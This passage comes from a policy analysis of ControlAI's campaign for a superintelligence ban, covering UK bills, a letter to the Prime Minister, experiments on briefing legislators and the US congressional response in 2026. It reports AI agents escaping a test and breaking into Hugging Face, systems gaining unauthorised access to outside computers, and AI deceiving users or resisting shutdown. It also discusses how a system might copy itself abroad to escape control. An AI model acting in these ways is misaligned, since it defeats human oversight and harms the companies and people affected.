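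The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November, but that debate does not seem to have happened. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate that Lake was due to open six days later as the first on the subject ever held in the Commons chamber, which it could not have been if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill.

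### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service, according to Stan. The group also included the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, McDonnell, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin and Arlene Foster, who used to lead Northern Ireland's government.

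The letter's signatories asked for something definite, although a critic could dismiss it as more empty talk because it is another list of names and ControlAI published it. Unlike a signer of the earlier statement, an MP who signed the letter and then voted against Sobel's bill would have to explain why. Labour signatories were also asking their own Prime Minister to reverse a decision that his government had announced three days earlier. The risk to their careers was probably smallest for the former ministers and the peers, many of whom no longer expect a job from him.

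Burnham did not change his mind about the bill, but this is poor evidence that the signatories were insincere, because a government with a large majority can refuse 70 people whether or not they are sincere. He has moved somewhat closer to their other request, a treaty against building superintelligence. Downing Street announced that he would put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But a compact built on his four guardrails would still let companies develop superintelligence if they could show that humans controlled it.

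### How many signers went further

| Act | Date | Lawmakers involved | Known signers of the statement | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, article or interview | By spring 2026 | Up to 21 | No count | Ridicule, hostile questions |
| Two Lords debates | January 2026 | No count | No count | Preparation time |
| Sponsoring NC12 | 18 March 2026 | 12 MPs | At least 4 | Friction with whips, for Labour MPs |
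| Introducing the bill | 8 September 2026 | Sobel | 1 | A speaking slot, open disagreement with his government |
| Letter to Burnham | 11 September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | At least 2 | Open disagreement with the Prime Minister, for Labour members |
| Leading a Commons debate | 19 November 2026 | Lake | 1 | Preparation time |

By the spring, at least about 87 of the roughly 120 signers had neither made a declaration that ControlAI counted nor backed NC12. At most 21 lawmakers had made such declarations and 12 had backed NC12, so about 87 signers would remain even if these were 33 different people who had all signed the statement. The real number was higher, since at least Sobel and Lake had done both. A few of the remaining signers may have spoken in the Lords debates without appearing in ControlAI's count. Of the 120 signers, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and could not have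 sponsored an amendment at Westminster.

The letter could change this picture a great deal, depending on how many of its signatories had also signed ControlAI's statement. In May, 93 of the statement's signers were MPs or peers. If nearly all of the letter's signatories came from that group, about three-quarters of the campaign's Westminster supporters have now asked for a ban, and Alfour's sequence is working much as he hoped. If only a handful did, ControlAI has mainly found new sympathizers. Of the signatories named above, only McDonnell and Goldsmith are known to have signed both the statement and the letter. Seventy lawmakers picked at random from the two chambers would include four or five signers of the statement, so finding 40 in a name-by-name comparison would be striking.

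At least 14 of the 93 did not sign the letter, even if "more than 70" means 79 and all of them had signed the statement. Some may have been ill, or unwilling to criticise the Prime Minister so early in his term. Others might want the regulation the statement requests but think a ban goes too far.

A signer's inaction is weak evidence of insincerity, because a worried peer with no bill to amend or debate to attend looks the same from outside as an indifferent one. Alfour says that most lawmakers have very little power to act alone, and that ControlAI has to come up with a suitable action for each of them.

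### Three other explanations

If the comparison showed that many lawmakers had signed both the statement and the letter, supporters of the campaign would say that signing the statement led them to take bolder action, but three other explanations would also fit.

Some signers may already have cared about AI risk. Lake is the critic's one success and also the campaign's best example of a lawmaker moving up the sequence. He signed the statement, gave a speech, sponsored NC12 and then secured a debate. But he may simply be an MP who takes an interest in AI and would have taken up the subject without the campaign. The debate also suited his party. Before it began, he told Davies that he was proud to see Plaid Cymru "at the forefront of this vital conversation". However sincere he is, an act that wins him credit shows little about whether he would take a political risk over the issue.

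ControlAI wrote the bill, helped to draft the amendment and published the letter. Lawmakers often rely on outside groups for drafting, and this is not improper. But an MP who adds her name to a finished text shows much less commitment than one who spends weeks writing it, and the list of sponsors doesn't show how much each of them did. Acts that signers organised without ControlAI's help would be better evidence of their commitment.

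The third explanation is that outside events made lawmakers more willing to act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside computers without permission during the summer. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become more prominent since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Lawmakers who had never heard of ControlAI were presumably more willing to act by the autumn too.

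The declarations in ControlAI's count, the Lords debates and NC12 all came before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain them. The bill and the letter came afterwards. ControlAI was offering MPs a draft bill by May, but none took it up until September. That delay suggests that signatures alone were not enough, and that the incidents or the change of Prime Minister helped prompt the bill.

A researcher could learn more by searching Hansard for each signer's remarks on superintelligence in the year before and the year after signing, then doing the same for similar members who never signed. If signers went from one mention a year to five while similar colleagues went from one to four, three-quarters of the signers' increase would be due to events that affected everyone. If the colleagues stayed at one, the campaign would have much stronger evidence that it had influenced signers. This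 method would account for the general rise in interest, but it couldn't separate the effect of signing from the effect of the briefing that usually came just before.

### What would refute the objection

Signing predicts later conduct to some degree, since signers are much more common among the backers of NC12 than they would be if the two were unrelated. This doesn't rule out the narrower objection that signers will add their names to further texts and make speeches but won't accept a real loss. No British lawmaker is known to have lost a job, a party's support or an election over superintelligence.

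The best test of the signers' commitment would be a Commons vote on a ban that the whips opposed. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for a referendum on EU membership, seven months after the People's Pledge began collecting MPs' names for one. lgonza mentions the rebellion as a sign of how favourable conditions were for that campaign, but it also shows how committed MPs can act when their party leadership objects. If a third of Labour's signers rebelled in a similar vote on superintelligence, and hardly any non-signing Labour MPs with similar records of rebellion did, it would be very hard to keep claiming that the signatures showed little commitment. If both groups rebelled at the same rate, the critics would have been right that signatures don't indicate how MPs will vote, which is what matters most for passing a law.

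It would also count if an MP won a high place in the ballot and used it to propose a ban when a popular local cause was available, or if a signer became a minister and kept pressing for a ban in public, or resigned when the government refused. The critic's own standard is easier to check, by ranking the subjects of each signer's speeches and questions over a year and seeing whether superintelligence is in the top five. Sobel might already meet that standard, and ten or twenty MPs who did would answer the critic.

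Signers have had no chance to take the hardest of these tests, a vote on a ban, because the Commons has never held one. The select committee that listed the ten gaps wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator that could pause high-risk training. If ministers agree, a signer could propose the ban as an amendment and press for a vote if the Speaker selected it.

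## Experiments on briefings, colleagues' positions and technical understanding

ControlAI has never chosen at random which lawmakers to brief, so no one can tell from its records whether a briefing had an effect or the lawmakers who accepted one were already more open. Political scientists have randomly assigned briefings on other subjects. Adam Zelizer ran several of these experiments in the legislature of a Southern US state that he does not name.

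### What a single briefing changes

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment with 76 legislators and 16 bills to help military veterans. A staffer from the Veterans Caucus, a cross-party group, met each legislator alone and explained the purpose, cost and effect on existing law of four bills picked at random for that legislator. The staffer made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Zelizer then recorded which bills each legislator cosponsored (publicly added their name to).

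Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills that the staffer had explained to them and 8.1% of those the staffer had not. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, so the result doesn't depend on who was willing to listen. By contrast, ControlAI has briefed fewer than one in ten of the UK lawmakers it contacted.

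Legislators signed on 41 times as cosponsors of bills that the staffer had explained to them. Judging by the rate for the other bills, about 25 of these would have happened anyway, so the meetings produced roughly 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings. ControlAI's briefings produced about one signature for every two briefings.

Almost all of the effect came from legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills, so the staffer mostly helped people act on sympathies they already had. Zelizer concludes that the information in the briefings mattered, and not just the news that a bill existed, because the effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which everyone must have noticed.

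These were favourable conditions. Few politicians want to oppose veterans, and only one of the six bills that reached a vote drew any votes against it. None of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists in the state represented veterans, so legislators probably had few other sources of information about the bills. The legislators were part-time and had little staff. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would influence a US senator on a prominent issue.

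### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

ControlAI is an advocacy group, so a neutral staffer is a poor stand-in for it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a second experiment in the same state, with a messenger more like ControlAI. Legislators were randomly assigned to get the same information from either the staffer or a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans and had once interned in the legislature. In the three later experiments, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators in a Northern state to tweet support for education funding.

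| Messenger and method | Act counted | Without the information | With it | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffer, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
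| Trade association president, by email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The staffer's raw lead of ten points shrinks to four after adjustment, because he happened to explain two bills that were popular anyway. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan colleague more than an outside advocate. That is plausible, but the gap between the staffer's result and the advocate's is about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7, so chance could explain it. The advocate's result is also compatible with a gain of up to about 3 points.

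Even so, the result counts against the claim by Miotti and colleagues that one honest conversation is often enough. The advocate was passionate, knew the legislators, and met 22 of the 24 people assigned to him. But he lacked two of ControlAI's advantages. Veterans' bills were already familiar to his listeners, and he couldn't quote Nobel laureates or the heads of the companies he hoped to restrain.

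The setting of a meeting may matter as much as the messenger. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment in which lobbying a legislator's aide raised the legislator's public support by 12 points, but only if the lobbyist took the aide to dinner. García Martínez came to a similar view after an MP offered her a drink in the coffee queue at Westminster. She declined because the meeting was already late. Her colleague accepted, and later explained that someone who rushes through their talking points looks like a salesperson. She now tells other campaigners to accept such offers.

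Segerie's advice to repeat the message remains largely untested on legislators. In the Northern state, the college lobbyist contacted some legislators two years in a row. They tweeted support in 1.2% of observations, compared with 2.4% for legislators who received the information in neither year. But each group had only 85 observations, so the difference is between one tweet and two.

Outside the United States, the results are more encouraging. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports on experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Informing mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Sending the letters is a government action, which goes further than cosponsoring a bill. But unlike a ban on superintelligence, a reminder letter is cheap, simple and within a mayor's own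 power to send.

### Voters on the doorstep

Segerie's more pessimistic figure comes from an experiment on voters that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020. It did find an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the exact middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Canvassers talked with voters about unauthorised immigrants. Attitudes did not change when canvassers only gave arguments. The effect came from conversations in which canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, and it lasted at least four months.

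Voters' responses are an imperfect guide to how lawmakers will react. Lawmakers may be easier to persuade, because fewer of them have settled views on superintelligence and because dealing with unfamiliar problems is part of their job. But a lawmaker who signs a statement has to consider colleagues, journalists and the party whips, while a voter risks nothing by answering a survey.

We can roughly compare these results on one scale by assuming that willingness to act follows a bell curve and that people act once their willingness passes a fixed threshold. On that assumption, the staffer, who raised cosponsorship from 8.1% to 13.5%, moved legislators by about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly four times the doorstep effect. In Britain, 48.5% of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed signed its statement, compared with about 3% of those it had not. If the briefings caused that whole difference,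 they moved lawmakers by about 1.8 standard deviations.

No experiment described here found anything close to that. ControlAI's staff ask directly for the signature, which the Veterans Caucus staffer did not do, and this can explain part of the gap. But much of the gap probably reflects who accepted a meeting.

### Do positions spread between colleagues?

Zelizer also tested cue-taking, in which a lawmaker adopts a position because a trusted colleague or expert holds it. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* combines the two veterans' experiments. Most of the legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends, and Zelizer tested whether they were more likely to cosponsor a bill if the staffer had explained it to a suitemate.

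The table shows how many percentage points each situation added to the cosponsorship rate, which was 10.4% when the staffer had not explained the bill to anyone in the office.

| Bills | Staffer briefed the legislator only | Staffer briefed an officemate only | Staffer briefed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | +4.5 | +3.5 | +11.8 |
| 17 that failed in committee | +5.2 | +0.3 | +9.5 |
| 15 that reached the floor | +3.4 | +8.6 | +13.9 |

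*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) reports that changing one legislator's mind can change others' positions too. For every ten cosponsorships that came from briefings, about eight more came from officemates. Being briefed and having a briefed officemate had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that campaigners should brief close colleagues on the same issue. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in twenty.

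This is the best experimental support for Miotti's claim that each supporter makes the next one easier to win, though it measured the effect of briefing legislators rather than of their public support. The staffer's briefing caused about one legislator in 22 to cosponsor a bill, and about one officemate in 29. If officemates had responded only to a colleague's name on the bill, nearly every extra name would have had to produce another. Legislators probably passed on what the staffer had told them, whether or not they cosponsored. Zelizer says his design can't identify how the influence spread, so it can't show whether a published name has an effect by itself.

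A figure of eight in ten also does not imply self-sustaining growth. If ten supporters won eight more, those eight won about six, and so on, the total would level off near 50. Support keeps growing only if each supporter wins at least one other on average. Zelizer measured a single step, inside offices of two or three people, so the second legislator had hardly anyone left to influence.

Officemates had a large effect on bills that reached the floor but almost none on bills that died in committee. Legislators apparently consult their colleagues when they will soon have to decide. ControlAI's statement never comes to a vote, which could be why signatures in Britain have grown roughly in step with meetings. If the Commons voted on a ban, positions for or against it might spread among MPs much faster than signatures have.

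Two other experiments found little cue-taking. One used the random assignment of offices in Congress, and the other looked for influence between legislators with similar ideologies. Unlike these experiments, Zelizer's looked at colleagues who had chosen each other's company. This may explain why his results are closer to those of older interview studies, in which legislators said that cues mattered for between 40% and 75% of their votes. *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer 2018) reports the second veterans' experiment separately. The officemate effect in that experiment was 6.4 points, with a standard error of 3.0, so evidence for the effect doesn't come from a single session.

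Friends in a legislature tend to belong to the same party. In the first experiment, nobody shared an office with a member of the other party, so support that spreads between friends could stay within one party. Zelizer also studied a bipartisan caucus in which sixteen first-term legislators put forward 45 bills and staff randomly chose one of each member's bills for the group to discuss. Discussion raised both cosponsorship and votes in favour, and it raised cosponsorship most among members of the opposite party from the bill's sponsor. He suggests that they knew least about those bills and so had most to learn. *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023), which re-examined his work on caucus discussions, notes how little evidence political scientists have about such discussions between sitting legislators. Zelizer's result is at least a reason for ControlAI to try briefing MPs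 from several parties together.

### How much lawmakers know about AI

Most of what is known about how well lawmakers understand AI comes from the people who brief them. García Martínez writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. This is a basic fact about modern AI systems, which developers train without being able to fully predict how they will behave. Segerie mentions people in charge of AI in a government who did not know what a jailbreak is (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). When he raised Mythos with ministers' advisers, some asked whether it was just hype.

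Both briefers run or work for organisations that exist to explain AI to officials, so they have a motive to find officials ignorant. They are also describing officials who have not yet been briefed. To judge what the signers understand, someone would have to ask them, a few months after the briefing, why a superintelligent AI might be hard to control. ControlAI does not appear to have done this, though it would take little effort.

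In a larger study of interest, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Engagement meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar, according to a summary on The Living Library, a website about governance research. Compared with the think tank descriptions, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so 100 responses would become 128 or 134.

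Legislators engaged more in states that had less previous experience with AI. Such data don't show whether these legislators were open-minded or just uninformed, but campaigners will find it easy to explain extinction risk to them in either case. Opponents will also find it easy to make their own case. One of the stories in the emails was about competition between the United States and China, which an industry lobbyist could use to argue for building superintelligence first.

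Not every politician wants to be informed, either. Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of research, but Kalla found in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018) that most of the American state legislators he studied did not care to learn what the public thought.

### What signers' own words and proposals reveal

The speeches and proposals that signers have put on record in Parliament give mixed evidence of their technical understanding. Sobel described superintelligence as a rogue power inside Britain's data centres. He is right on the important point that a system could pursue its own aims, which is the danger that worries ControlAI. Many politicians still think of AI only as a tool that criminals might misuse. His placing of the threat in Britain is more doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence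 are mostly American, and a system that escaped from a data centre in Texas could harm Britain without running on a British computer. Sobel's bill partly addresses this by requiring the government to seek a global ban.

NC12, the amendment that he and at least three other signers backed, has a similar strength and weakness. AI needs hardware and electricity, so a power to shut down data centres would give ministers real control over it. But they could use that power only after something had compromised an important network and they had reason to think that AI was involved. By then, a system capable of causing a catastrophe might have copied itself abroad, where a British order would not apply.

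The bill's definition of superintelligence, which depends on the damage a system could do, is harder to defend. The ban has to work before a system is built, but a developer would struggle to know at that stage whether the system would meet the definition. Limits on computing power, or on abilities such as automated AI research, are easier to check in advance. The bill's restrictions on the technologies that lead to superintelligence could achieve much of this, and MPs who wanted to improve the bill would do well to focus on them.

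But ControlAI wrote the bill and helped with NC12, so neither text shows how much the MPs themselves understand. The small amendment by Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones has little to do with extinction, but it is better evidence of understanding because they had spotted a possible gap in a legal definition. Exchanges in which a well-prepared minister challenges a signer would be even better evidence.

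### The objection from technical ignorance

The serious objection to the campaign is that lawmakers may sign without understanding the problem well enough to defend their position or judge a bill. Suppose a signer knows only that famous scientists are worried. A lobbyist tells her that his company's models already follow instructions, that newer ones follow them better, and that a ban would hand the technology to China. If she understood the problem, she could ask how the company knows that a model will still obey once it can recognise and outwit its tests. Without that understanding, she has no reply and may quietly drop the subject. If she keeps supporting a ban, she may vote for a law that bans the wrong thing, because she can't tell a good definition from a bad one.

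The sponsor of one of Zelizer's 16 bills had made a serious drafting error, which the briefings covered. Among legislators who had no briefing on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those briefed, both figures were about 16 or 17 points lower. Zelizer takes this as a sign that legislators care whether a bill is sound when someone tells them about its flaws. But this is only one bill, which he singled out afterwards, and the difference in cosponsorship could easily be due to chance.

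The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings but before asking for cosponsors in the floor debate, so some of the legislators seem to have held back because of a flaw that no longer existed. A briefing can evidently influence a lawmaker for a while, which is good news for ControlAI. But lawmakers who can't assess a subject for themselves may also keep believing what they heard first after it stops being true, which can happen within months in AI.

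### Can lawmakers rely on experts?

Defenders of the campaign can answer that no legislator understands most of what she votes on. A politician can make pandemics a priority without being able to explain how a virus copies itself. Signers of ControlAI's statement similarly endorse a priority and leave explaining the mechanism to scientists.

Evidence from Congress suggests that lawmakers follow colleagues who become better informed about a subject. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with these members then began voting with them more often on the new committee's subjects. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) likewise describes state legislators with a scientific or technical education as trusted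 sources for their colleagues.

On this view, ControlAI needs a handful of members who understand AI well enough to answer a lobbyist and whom the others trust, rather than 125 experts. García Martínez says a lawmaker's background in computer science affects how a meeting goes more than their party does. A campaigner who followed the research would meet each such member several times before trying to meet everyone once.

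AI experts disagree about extinction risk, which makes it harder to rely on them, but disagreement alone isn't enough to reject the statement. Suppose one expert in five puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the other four put it at 0.1%. A lawmaker who can't tell who is right and weights them all equally would estimate about 2%. Most people would call a 2% chance of everyone dying a priority. She can reach that conclusion without understanding any of the technical arguments, as long as the worried minority is competent and sincere.

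The same averaging won't tell her whether to ban superintelligence, license it or fund research into controlling it, because that choice depends on why the experts disagree. Licensing might be enough if the optimists are right that developers can learn to control each system before building the next, but it would come too late if control fails suddenly at some level of ability. She can't settle this by counting signatures, and the people warning of extinction don't all support the same policy. Even the British statement does slightly more than set a priority, since its sentence about security is a prediction on which experts differ.

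Politicians seem able to judge expert evidence by simple features. The Brazilian mayors sensibly gave more weight to larger studies, but they gave the same weight to studies from rich and poor countries, although a policy that works in one may fail in the other. A lawmaker impressed by a Nobel prize is using a similar shortcut, which works reasonably well for deciding whether to take a warning seriously but much less well for choosing between two laureates who recommend different laws.

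So technical ignorance matters little for the British statement but a great deal for the ban that is supposed to follow it. To measure its effect on support for the ban, campaigners could have a sceptical expert brief a randomly chosen half of the signers, then ask all the signers to back the bill. If those who heard the sceptic were nearly as willing as the rest, that would show the first briefing had given them more than a list of worried scientists.

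## Statements by US lawmakers and the risk of partisan backlash

lgonza credits ControlAI with most of the British signatures, partly because no other country's lawmakers had acknowledged extinction risk so strongly. The United States is a good place to test that reasoning. Campaigners there have mostly asked members of Congress for meetings rather than signatures, and several people have searched the public record for what members said anyway.

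### Counts of statements in Congress

Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used one AI model to search the web for statements by each member of Congress. A second model scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities. In January 2026, about 20 members took AGI seriously, while the search found nothing substantial about AI from 151 others. The scores had no obvious connection to ideology, but members with similar scores could draw very different conclusions. The Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie worried only about losing an AI race to China, while the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Bill Foster also worried about safety.

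By mid-2026 a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, listed 40 current members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. The reported doubling time of 5.5 months doesn't fit those figures, because at that rate a single member in early 2023 would have become about 150 by mid-2026. If the handful was five, the number doubled about every 13 months. The 5.5-month figure may describe only the latest growth, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

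In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) repeated the count in November for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Claude, an AI model, graded each member's statements. Amram then checked nearly all the Senate grades but fewer of the House grades.

| Count | Date | Members | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January 2026 | About 20 | Taking AGI seriously, even if only as a race with China |
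| AI Policy Network | Mid-2026 | 40 | Publicly discussing AGI or loss of control |
| Amram | November 2026 | 162 (42 senators, 120 representatives) | Taking catastrophic risk seriously |

The criteria differ, and Amram's count includes people who had just won their seats. But the 42 senators whose grades a person had checked outnumber everyone on the mid-2026 list, so much of the increase is probably real.

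The 44 MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026 also made up about 7% of the House of Commons. The two shares measure different things, because discussing AGI can commit a politician to less than signing a warning about extinction. Still, the American figures weaken lgonza's inference, because they show that many lawmakers can start talking about the danger without a list to sign. But the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and others were lobbying Congress throughout, so the figures don't show that lawmakers will do so without campaigners.

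### September 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. He said AI developers sincerely thought their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, The Indian Express reported.

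Members of both parties responded within days. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the subject "scary stuff" on a television talk show, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat calling for Congress to "act with urgency".

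President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing to China. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* described splits within both parties as well as between them. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected the emergency session that Luna wanted. On the left, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, while some Democrats preferred safety reviews and compulsory reporting.

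Some members also wrote to Johnson asking him to keep the House in session until it had passed AI safeguards. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, describes them as a group of Democrats led by Sam Liccardo. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a bipartisan group of ten who urged the House leadership that month to speed up AI bills. The two reports may describe the same letter or separate ones. Johnson still sent members home to campaign for the November elections.

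The Senate seemed closer to acting. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been working on a bill about catastrophic risks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. One idea was a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By 29 September, after three weeks of unusually strong alarm and many statements from lawmakers, no law had passed and the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

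### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September and in the House a day later. It defines superintelligence as AI that either exceeds human cognitive abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Regulators could apply the first condition by testing a system's abilities, whereas the definition in Sobel's British bill depends on the harm a system could do.

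Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Companies could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison. Companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

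A lawmaker who wanted to ban only superintelligence would have good reason to vote against the bill, because it would also halt products that companies are developing now. ControlAI has shown a narrower draft to congressional offices in both parties. Miotti says the draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. Neither the Senate nor the House version had left committee by November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January.

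### After the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of these voters were probably not thinking of extinction. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash against data centres largely to electricity bills, noise and other local effects.

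The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, said that a pause and a ban should top the Democrats' agenda from "day 1". Democratic leaders have promised to make AI a priority but have not adopted the ban. Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and lost on 1 December. Amram gives Van Hollen the highest grade for his statements on the risk and Schumer the next highest, so both candidates acknowledge the danger.

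In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading proposals were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules, and kill switches that would let companies stop their own systems. Meanwhile, a new group called Irreplaceable had started a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development.

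A ban would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. So before 2029, a ban that only Democrats support can become law only if Trump changes his mind.

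### Did campaigning or events make lawmakers speak?

The timing suggests that events mattered most. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links the new proposals in both parties to the summer's break-ins. Raw Story's earlier report, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, says that news of Anthropic's Mythos model alerted Congress in the spring. Miotti, who has a strong incentive to credit campaigners, says that Coxon's warning alerted lawmakers around the world.

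Campaigners had also met too few members to have caused the reaction alone. ControlAI's American staff had reached at most about a fifth of congressional offices. The policy adviser Sam Silverman told Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

Some lawmakers had spoken before the July break-in, though, in direct response to an advocate. At a House hearing in June 2025, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified about superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, then asked whether a loss of control by any country could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contain. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". According to an article on Rep. Min's website, Beall also spoke at a later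 discussion, where Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction".

Politicians' accounts of their own reasons aren't conclusive. After Coxon resigned, Sanders quoted him and said "That is why" he would soon introduce a ban, according to Common Dreams. But Axios had reported Sanders's plan on 3 September, five days before the resignation. MeriTalk reported that his office had at first justified the bill by citing the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Coxon may have helped Sanders win attention for the bill, but he can't have inspired it.

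Coxon's resignation is also hard to classify. No system failed that day, but an insider said publicly what many of his colleagues believed, which is what ControlAI asks lawmakers to do, and he made some personal sacrifice to say it. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a similar warning in 2023, with far less effect on Congress. Coxon's warning probably had more effect because AI agents had since broken into a company, which made it sound less like science fiction.

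#### Who learns from a warning?

People who expect events to do the persuading can point out that one summer moved more members of Congress than years of meetings had. If that is right, campaigners should save their money and have a bill ready for the next accident. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that a warning event changes someone's mind only under three conditions:

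- The event shows something that the person already believed would be a sign of danger.
- The person can recognise it quickly.
- It points to an obvious next step.

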